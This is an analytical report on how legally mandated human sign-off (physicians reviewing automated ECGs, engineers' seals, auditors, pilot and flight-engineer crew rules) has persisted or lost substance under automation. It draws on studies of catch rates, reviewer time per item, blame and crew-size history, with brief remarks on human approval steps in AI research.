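# How mandated human sign-off fared in professions and industries that were automated

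## What a mandated human sign-off is, and who kept one after automation

Many professions and industries require a person to approve, sign or attend work that machines now largely do. For example, software in an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine measures the recording of the heart's electrical activity and produces a provisional diagnosis. A physician then reviews the diagnosis, changes it if necessary, and makes it final. *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), the coverage policy of CMS, the agency that runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, covers the review and interpretation of ECGs "only by a physician". It covers computer analysis under the same conditions as other ECG services.

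Physicians do change automated ECG reports. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the computer's report with the final one for 159,630 ECGs that 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles finalised between 2011 and 2023. The two differed in 31.3 percent of cases. Where the software had reported an "anterior infarct", meaning damage to the front wall of the heart, physicians removed the finding 44.6 percent of the time. The share of reports they changed fell from 42.2 percent in 2011–12 to 18.4 percent in 2023, with some rises in between.

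A mandated sign-off is a rule that a named or qualified human, the signer, must approve, sign or attend automated work before it counts or goes ahead. The signer is normally expected to examine the work, have the power to refuse it and bear the blame if it turns out wrong. The Alabama Administrative Code includes all three in its definition of an engineer's duty: "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for" the work. In practice, a signer may meet only some of these conditions.

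Examination is the easiest part of a sign-off to lose. British data-protection law now directly addresses rubber stamps, which are approvals from signers who have not examined the work. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, quotes a new article under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A token approval therefore does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has applied the same test in full since 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that the regulator has put draft guidance on the reforms out for consultation.

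A person can also examine the work without having the power to change it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group Ofqual had set up could not alter how the algorithm was applied. Under the Spanish data-protection agency's guidance, AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

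Sign-offs also differ in how much power they give the signer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by how far a person's answers can alter a program's result. It treats the person as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for a source that a program can consult during its calculation. A driver who can only take or ignore the single route that a navigation program proposes is doing trivial monitoring. A driver who picks from several routes is performing an endpoint action, in which the machine hands over once and the human's choice is the output. In involved interaction, the human and the machine pass the work back and forth with no fixed limit. Under this scheme, a signer who can only approve or reject is a trivial monitor, while a physician who rewrites an ECG report performs an endpoint action. But the word "trivial"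 understates the power of a veto, which can prevent harm by stopping an unsafe departure, and the paper itself notes that gatekeeping at the end of a process may be crucial to safety.

A signer can be blamed for a failure they had neither the time nor the authority to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, uses the term in an overview of American legislation and asks who will be liable when a worker follows a bad recommendation.

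### Signatures and required presence

Engineers sign drawings, physicians sign diagnoses and auditors sign accounts, while pilots and train crews meet the requirement by being on board. A signature leaves a named record, so researchers can count how often signers changed something. Presence leaves much less evidence, since a flight is usually uneventful whether or not the pilot is attentive. But crew rules specify a number of people, so researchers can fairly easily establish when that number falls.

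The two forms can overlap. The CMS policy that calls for a physician's interpretation also requires a physician's presence for emergency ECGs performed by portable X-ray suppliers. Medicare pays for these only if a physician attends during the test or immediately afterwards. The two forms belong in one comparison because both require a person's time for the work to go ahead, and both raise the question of what that person does with the time.

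### Where the mandates come from

Some mandates are statutes. A 2026 Washington state law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Khan sorts the American laws and bills into four types. The first requires only some human review. The second gives the worker the right to reject, modify or override the output. The third requires the reviewer to weigh evidence beyond the algorithm's recommendation, and the fourth reserves named tasks, such as nursing assessments, for people. Under some bills of the first type, any human review of a healthcare document frees a business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a cursory glance can exempt it. SB 947, a California bill on hiring and firing, would instead require the reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker.

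Licensing rules bind the individual professional, who can lose the right to practise. Labour contracts can also mandate sign-off, and Khan points to collective agreements in which unions have secured strong human-review provisions for their members. Payers and insurers enforce it by withholding money. The American health insurer Priority Health, in its billing policy *ECG interpretation* (2025), requires a legible signature and asks the physician to record agreement or disagreement with the computer's findings. It does not pay for a report that reads only "ECG – normal", which it takes as a sign that the physician merely glanced at the result.

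An organisation can also impose the rule on itself. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, with no legal force of its own. One of its proposals is that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions such as disciplinary proceedings. An AI laboratory that keeps a human approval step for its models' code by internal policy can likewise drop it without asking a legislature, a licensing board or a union.

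### Four professions

An engineer's seal on a drawing certifies that the engineer was in responsible charge, the legal standard by which state licensing boards require engineers to have directed or controlled the work they seal. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the council of American licensing boards, defines the standard as "direct control and personal supervision" and lets a board fine engineers or revoke their licences for sealing work that doesn't meet it. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, says that reviewing a design after the fact, without involvement in producing it, does not meet the definition. North Carolina has since dropped the word "employee" from its rule, according to the state's licensing board (NCBELS, 2024), but still requires full professional knowledge and control of the work. Computers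 took over much structural calculation from the 1960s and most drafting from the 1980s.

A pilot vouches for a flight by taking command of it. US airline rules in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, give the pilot in command "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft" and responsibility for the safety of everyone on board. Autopilots could hold height and heading before the Second World War, automatic landing entered airline service in the 1960s, and flight-management computers took over much of the navigation in the 1980s. The airline rules published by GPO (2010), the federal printing office, required at least two pilots and barred one person from filling two required roles. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes regulations, still listed the two-pilot minimum in February 2026. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command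 on smaller commercial aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

Physicians who sign an ECG report confirm that they interpreted the trace personally, and payers require the signature. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history from the University of Glasgow, dates the first work on automating the task to 1957, in Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington. Glasgow Royal Infirmary had a computer system for routine interpretation around 1971, and most ECG machines on sale now offer a diagnosis. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* (Sankaranarayanan, AlNajjar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1976 evaluation that put the early programs' overall accuracy at 80 percent and concluded that an experienced physician should read the trace again. By 2006 computers were interpreting more than 100 million ECGs a year.

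An auditor's report is an attestation, a signed statement that something (here, a company's accounts) meets a stated standard. The auditor vouches that the accounts as a whole are free of errors large enough to mislead, not that every figure is correct. Company and securities laws require the report, and lenders often ask for one where the law does not. Computers took over bookkeeping from the 1950s and 1960s, followed by audit software that could search a whole ledger for odd entries. Long before that, auditors relied on sampled review, in which a person checks only a fraction of the outputs, and their signature never depended on checking every transaction.

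### Lifespan and substance

Lifespan is the time from when automation could do the underlying task to when the human requirement ended, if it did. The start date can be disputed. For the ECG, counting from the Glasgow system of 1971 gives 55 years so far. But a program that was right four times in five could not yet do the physician's job, and *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017), a review in a leading cardiology journal, still called confirmation by an experienced reader essential. A stricter observer would start the count much later, and would say that the rule survived for most of those 55 years because the machine needed checking. The end date can also be unclear under staged removal, in which an authority drops human approval in steps and allows each step only once earlier results meet a set standard. Where a rule still stands, its lifespan to date is a minimum.

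Substance is the degree to which the signer examines the work and can change or stop it. Its indicators are the time spent on each item, the share of outcomes the signer changes, the catch rate (the share of the machine's errors that the human checker finds), the power to refuse, and the penalties for careless signing. An organisation can measure or set most of these. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, a log of every override, an audit of a fixed sample of decisions (10 percent, for example), and the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal.

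The share of outcomes that reviewers change is easy to collect but also easy to misinterpret. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians changed fewer reports from newer versions of the software, which is consistent with the software improving. But physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of reports, against 41.5 percent for those with 16 to 23 years, so physicians may have left some reports unchanged out of deference to the software. This explanation is uncertain, because the most senior group changed only 28.4 percent and Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change.

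Catch rate comes closer to the purpose of the rule. A Swedish primary-care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, supplies the numbers for a worked example. ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart-rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians failed to correct 36 of the false diagnoses, and 12 patients received anticoagulant drugs inappropriately as a result. That leaves 53 errors caught, a catch rate of about 60 percent. If e is the machine's error rate and c the catch rate, then

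- share of outcomes usefully changed = e × c = 0.09 × 0.60, or about 5 percent;
- share of outcomes still wrong after sign-off = e × (1 − c) = 0.09 × 0.40, or about 4 percent.

A perfect checker would have changed only 9 percent of these diagnoses. As a machine improves, the share of outcomes that even a diligent signer changes falls towards zero. A low share then no longer distinguishes a careful signer from one who approves everything without checking.

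The Swedish figures cover only false alarms, so they cannot show how often physicians missed a disorder that the software had also missed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. Measuring how often reviewers catch either kind of error requires someone who knows where the errors are, usually a second expert or a tester who planted them. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly planting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

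Penalties are harder to interpret, because a penalty is evidence that the sign-off is a real check only where the signer could have acted differently. Under the NCEES template, each day of a continued violation may count as a separate offence, which gives an engineer a strong reason to look at the work before sealing it. The threat of a penalty does little when a reviewer has no time to look or no authority to refuse. The EDPS checklist calls for failures to trigger a review of the whole system instead of a search for a scapegoat, and AB 2575, a California bill that Khan describes, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

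Policy, trust or law may keep some human approvals in AI research after AI systems can do the step themselves. How long these approvals last will affect the pace of research. Whether they make it safer depends on how much of the work the signers still examine and can stop.

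## Theories of why sign-off rules persist and lose substance

A sign-off rule can stay in force after the signer has stopped checking anything. Psychologists who study automation have mostly tried to explain why the checking weakens, while legal scholars have mostly tried to explain why lawmakers keep requiring the sign-off. Their theories lead to different predictions about when a rule will end, so they can be tested against the history of these rules.

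### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how human checking weakens. It mainly concerns operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what state the plant is in. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15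 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Managers often respond by making the operator keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". They can also sign a record without noticing what it says. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

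That argument is weaker where work is easier to check than to produce. For example, an engineer can test a computer's beam design with a rough hand calculation. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so a signer with an afternoon to review a finished document is much better placed than an operator responding to alarms. Her theory applies best to crew members who must act within seconds and to signers with so many documents that they can spend little more than seconds on each.

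Chiodo and colleagues describe a case that fits it closely. French fire alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, because the authorities want to avoid false callouts. When the alarm went off at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, someone therefore had to confirm the fire in person. The employee on duty was on his third day, the alarm message did not give the location, and the guard went to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

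If Bainbridge is right, sign-off should lose substance as a machine becomes more reliable, and lose more when the people who once did the work by hand retire. As remedies, she proposed regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. She warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. The planted anomalies in the EDPS checklist carry this risk, although testers can reduce it by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were artificial.

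### Who takes the blame

An organisation can still use a signer who catches no errors as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but misleading readings led the operators to think too much water was flowing, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

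Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Elish traces part of the blame they received to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's error.

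Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Operators are more likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong and the news breaks at once.

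In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the safety driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes, received the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, and bore all the criminal liability. But the driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. This was a real lapse, though Bainbridge's theory predicts lapses of this kind.

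Chiodo and colleagues also argue that when a person only approves or rejects the machine's output, investigators can easily establish what that person decided. A person who exchanges questions and corrections with the machine throughout has more influence, but investigators may be unable to work out whose input caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. If so, an organisation that wants someone to blame has reason to prefer a bare approval step, which gives the signer the least influence.

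Courts could weaken that incentive by dividing the blame. Chiodo and colleagues cite British asbestos cases in which nobody could establish which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer. The court made each employer pay damages in proportion to the worker's exposure there. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to people outside it.

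### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) asked whether policymakers had any evidence that human oversight works. He searched recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, academic and news coverage of AI regulation, and documents about American risk-scoring tools for criminal justice and child welfare. He found 41 documents that required or recommended human judgement when an algorithm makes a particular decision. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance and ten concerned the risk-scoring tools.

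Green then sorted the documents by their central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data-protection law does. Fourteen, including all ten on risk scoring, stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. The sample wasn't random, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

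He first objects that people cannot do what the policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human, although courts can resist this. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, as Chiodo and colleagues describe it, the EU's top court treated a lender's decisions as solely automated because the lender relied so heavily on a credit agency's score.

Giving officials discretion often fails too. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers who supervised a live facial-recognition system judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Efforts to make human input "meaningful" also have limits, because explanations of an algorithm's output can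 make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff were able to override many of their algorithm's errors.

Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any sentence. To improve sentencing, the score must change some sentences, and then the court's worries about its accuracy apply in full. Better checking would not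 answer critics who object to a system's purpose, such as police surveillance, and might make the system harder to oppose.

A policymaker could answer that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than none. But Green does not propose simply removing the reviewer. He wants institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify in writing that it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the human role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

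- Where the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most or all of the work. Too much human involvement could make the results worse.
- Where the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit.

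Any human oversight would have to pass experimental tests, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. But this approval is itself a sign-off, and a council given many technical reports can rubber-stamp them too.

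### The case for taking the human out

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that lawmakers often require a human where automation does better, and that the law should sometimes require automation and even prohibit human intervention. She objects that lawmakers judge AI by its failures without comparing it with people. She would compare the two on performance, scale, opacity, ease of detecting failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

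Lobel's main example is trucking. California legislators passed a bill in 2023 to require human safety operators in self-driving trucks, and a nearly identical one in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Supporters defended the first bill as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. She replies that whether a truck is safe and what society owes displaced drivers are separate questions, and that retraining and social policy should address the second.

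Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, but Green notes that blaming drivers obscures the role of car makers and traffic engineers. She also cites an aviation rule that lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. This rule does require automation, but the pilots stay on board. Bainbridge's concern also remains, since a machine that is safer on average may still need a person in rare failures.

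Lobel and Green disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Lobel says that a shift to risk scoring reduces racial bias overall, while Green says that judges who had risk scores made racial disparities worse. These claims can both be true, because a score may be fairer than a judge's unaided decision and still lead to unfair results when judges choose which scores to follow. Lobel would limit the judge's role, while Green would question the use of the score. Both would let a well-tested algorithm do most of the work in routine decisions.

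### Minutes per item

Even a skilled and motivated signer needs time. The time available for each item is

minutes per item = (reviewer hours × 60) / number of items.

A reviewer with 6 hours and 60 items can spend 6 minutes on each. If automation raises the number of items to 3,600, the reviewer has 6 seconds for each. Keeping the original 6 minutes would take 60 reviewers. The one reviewer could instead examine 60 items properly and approve the other 3,540 unseen, but if errors are spread evenly, even a perfect checker would then catch only 1.7 percent of them. A reviewer who knew which items were doubtful could do better, but would probably depend on the machine to identify them.

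These figures are upper limits, because a signer who has six minutes may use only one. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets push officials towards routine acceptance, and that review can become "procedural theater". Public agencies often adopt AI to save time, and careful review uses up part of that saving.

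When volume rises, an organisation can hire more signers, slow the machine down, try to change the rule, or let each signer spend less time. Hiring and slowing down cost money, and changing the rule may take years. An organisation can often cut the time per item without permission, because most rules require a signature without setting a minimum review time. Review can therefore lose its substance while the rule stays the same. The workload cap in the EDPS checklist would prevent this.

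### Why the rules stay, and when they should end

A sign-off can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for the human, including protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down, and serving as a "warm body", which mainly preserves someone's job. A rule can therefore fail to catch errors and still do what its supporters want.

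Liability is one reason to keep sign-off rules. Injured people need someone to sue, and a company would often prefer that to be someone other than its own chief engineer. Elish recounts that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which would have left them responsible for the manoeuvre.

Workers and licensed professions also defend tasks that bring them income and status. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last symbol of their former status. A profession can defend a sign-off rule on safety grounds for similar reasons and may still be right, so its motives alone do not show whether the rule is useful.

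Public distrust of machines can keep a sign-off rule in place after the machine has become better than the person at the task. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's prediction that self-driving cars would have to be far safer than people before the public accepted them. She suspects that laws requiring a human reinforce this distrust. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that public preferences may in time shift towards decisions by AI.

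Finally, a sign-off rule may persist because it costs little, or because the people who pay for it can't change it. When a signature takes six seconds, they have little reason to fight for repeal, even if the sign-off has lost its substance. By contrast, a second pilot or a train guard costs a full wage on every trip, however little there is to do.

Each explanation implies a different end for the rule, and each could turn out to be wrong:

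| Why the rule persists | When it should end | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The person still catches errors or handles rare failures | The machine does as well alone, even in rare failures, or can stop safely by itself | The rule lasts for decades after that point |
| Someone has to take the blame | A manufacturer, operator or insurer accepts liability | The rule continues unchanged after liability moves |
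| Workers or a profession defend it | The group loses bargaining power or accepts compensation | The rule ends despite strong, united opposition from the group |
| The public trusts a person more | People become used to unattended systems | The rule ends while most of the public still objects |
| It costs little, or others pay | Costs rise for someone with the power to change the rule | An expensive rule survives although those who pay could end it |

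Several of these reasons can support the same rule, so removing one may not change the rule. Comparing different kinds of rules helps show which reasons matter most. If cost matters most, crew requirements should end sooner than signature requirements. If the handling of rare failures matters most, trains should lose their crews before aircraft do, because a train can usually stop safely and an aircraft in flight cannot.

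## How long crew requirements lasted on aircraft and trains

Airliners crossing the oceans in the 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Large airliners now need only the two pilots. Crews on American freight trains shrank from five or six people to an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor. The other posts disappeared after machines took over their work, sometimes decades later.

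Airlines dropped radio operators and navigators route by route as they fitted new equipment, so neither job has an exact end date. Radio operators handled Morse code, and pilots could do without them once voice radio reached far enough. In the 1920s, American domestic airlines added one only occasionally, where the pilot could not easily reach the set, according to a 1981 history by Nick Komons in *World*, the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Ocean flights kept radio operators longer, mostly into the 1950s. Navigators stayed until Doppler radar and inertial systems could track an aircraft's position without star sightings, which happened on most ocean routes in the 1960s and early 1970s.

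### The airliner's third seat

The flight engineer began as a mechanic. Pan American put one on some of its aircraft in 1933 because it flew to parts of Latin America with few repair facilities, and on its later flying boats the engineer could reach the engines in flight. By 1940, when TWA put an engineer on its Boeing Stratoliner, the job had shifted to taking over manual tasks from the pilots, although the government had certified the aircraft for a crew of two.

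After the Second World War, pilots argued that four-engine cockpits were too complex for two people. The two-engine DC-3 had 188 items that needed the pilots' attention, while the DC-4 had 343 and the DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but 395 of them were assigned to a flight engineer with a separate panel, which left the pilots with 234. The airlines replied that automatic carburettors and better engine gauges had made the pilots' job easier.

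A series of fatal crashes in 1947 strengthened the pilots' case. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and in April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which made the safety rules at the time, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Komons calls this "an odd rule". An aircraft's weight does not determine how busy its pilots are, and none of the crashes had happened because the crew lacked an engineer. Most of the crashes had involved the DC-4, which at 73,000 pounds fell below the threshold.

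The DC-6 was above the threshold, but airlines were already flying it with two people, and it had no engineer's station. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that an engineer would have nothing to do and would "only get in the way". The CAB refused, saying that an engineer in the jump seat, a spare seat in the middle of the cockpit, would provide an extra pair of eyes. But an engineer sitting there could not reach any of the controls, so from the rule's first day an engineer on the DC-6 could not relieve the pilots of mechanical tasks, which was the rule's stated purpose.

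The CAB also did not specify whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Most airlines chose mechanics, four chose pilots, and United used both. The two groups had rival unions, the Flight Engineers International Association and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). Over ten years, the right to represent the engineers at three airlines changed hands seven times. One pilot recalled chalk marks on a cockpit floor that showed who was responsible for what.

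Jets made the dispute worse. A Boeing 707 or DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots on board than one of them, so pilots feared for their jobs. In 1956 ALPA demanded a qualified pilot in every crew seat on jets. It argued on safety grounds that pilots would coordinate better with another pilot, who could also replace one of them in an emergency.

American Airlines had already promised the third seat to its mechanics. To avoid a strike that would ground its new jets, it kept the mechanic and added another pilot. This fourth crew member sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no meaningful duties, and other airlines soon carried one too. People in the industry called him the "featherbird", after "featherbedding", which means keeping unneeded workers on the payroll. Airlines needed nearly six years and a presidential commission to get rid of the post. Members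 of the pilots' union, ALPA, helped by crossing the picket lines of striking engineers and taking their seats, and the union ended up holding the third seat at all but four U.S. airlines.

The FAA repealed the weight rule in April 1965, 17 years after the CAB had adopted it. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the change to a 1964 CAB study, which concluded that workload should determine crew size. Under the new rule, a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could handle the workload in the aircraft's cockpit. The FAA certified the two-engine DC-9 for two pilots in 1965.

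After repeal, some new aircraft still flew with a third crew member. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but pilots wanted three. In 1970 federal arbitrators set United's crew at three for the length of its next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier accepted the same. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha fly the 737 with two, citing the light traffic and fair weather on its routes. Frontier's pilots agreed to a crew of two in 1976. Wien's went on strike over the issue in 1977 and accepted two-person crews in 1979. United kept the third crew member from 1968 until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. These airlines all flew the 737, so its technology cannot explain why their crew sizes differed. Union bargaining explains most of the difference, though the arbitrators also weighed local flying conditions.

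### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots, and the pilots' union, ALPA, objected. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force and gave it 120 days to review that decision and determine whether two people could safely fly the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767. Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the outcome, held ten days of public hearings, and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

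The unions argued that a third person added a margin of safety when several things went wrong together. They mostly did not claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They said automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the crew's work, and that a third person could help spot other aircraft in crowded airspace. Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that a third person with little to do would become bored and distract the other two. If cabin calls and company radio messages were overloading crews, they said, the remedy was to keep those out of the cockpit. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

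Both sides cited accident statistics, so the task force did its own analysis. It took 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 and picked out the 74 in which investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
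| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. For crew-related accidents, two-person crews did better per departure and worse per hour. The length of the flights explains the reversal. Dividing a rate per departure by the matching rate per hour gives the average flight time:

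- two-person crews: 2.86 / 3.09 = about 0.9 hours;
- three-person crews: 6.28 / 3.47 = about 1.8 hours.

Three-person crews flew trips about twice as long, so they spent more time cruising for each takeoff and landing. Most accidents happen near airports, so the rate per departure is usually the fairer measure.

Even that rate does not isolate the third person's effect, because the two groups flew different aircraft on different routes. The 737 allows a better comparison, since airlines flew it with both crew sizes. The task force found no significant difference there, but accidents are so rare that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The investigation files did not help, because none of the 74 inquiries had considered crew size as a cause. Accident records also leave out any crash that a third person prevented.

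Incident reports come closer to measuring prevention, and some supported the unions. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews saw another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 percent of cases, roughly the share expected if all three were looking equally hard. But three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure, which could mean that they had more or noticed more. McLucas and colleagues did not rely on the altitude and sighting reports, because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and crew size often had to be inferred.

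They concluded unanimously that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They thought the same would probably hold for the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310. They judged two-person aircraft "at least as safe" as three-person ones, though they called the safety data contradictory in places and inconclusive in others. This goes somewhat further than the data support, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Still, the two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

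ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the verdict. Eastern Air Lines, the 757's first customer, had promised its unions a third crew member on the 757, but it entered service with a crew of two. Flight engineers kept working in older jets with an engineer's panel, such as the Boeing 727 and the early 747s, until airlines retired those jets. Most of the jets had left passenger service by the 2000s.

### Why airliners still have a second pilot

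US rules have required a second pilot on larger airliners since October 1931. When the government first proposed this in 1930, an executive of Colonial Airways replied that his aircraft carried about seven passengers per trip and that such a large crew would be "an economic absurdity". The government withdrew the proposal, but the next year it required a second pilot on aircraft that could carry 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds, and on smaller aircraft when the pilot flew long days. New airliners soon exceeded those limits, which made the second pilot almost universal.

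The requirement is now 95 years old and has lasted about 60 years since automatic landing arrived. Counting from that date is open to the same objection as the start date used for the ECG, because an automatic landing system doesn't choose an airport in an emergency or detect that the captain is ill.

Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined for EASA whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres and their partners reviewed the literature, interviewed industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. The first, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and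 the second, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and system failures. In the concept they tested, one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes. That time included 15 minutes after waking, when the pilot could not act or take part in decisions, and then a briefing.

They identified several hazards:

- **No second check.** In one scenario the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and it went uncorrected until the other pilot returned.
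- **Sleep inertia.** Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. Crews found even the 15-minute wait hard to respect, and thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit out an emergency.
- **Incapacitation.** In a simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors do not detect it as reliably.
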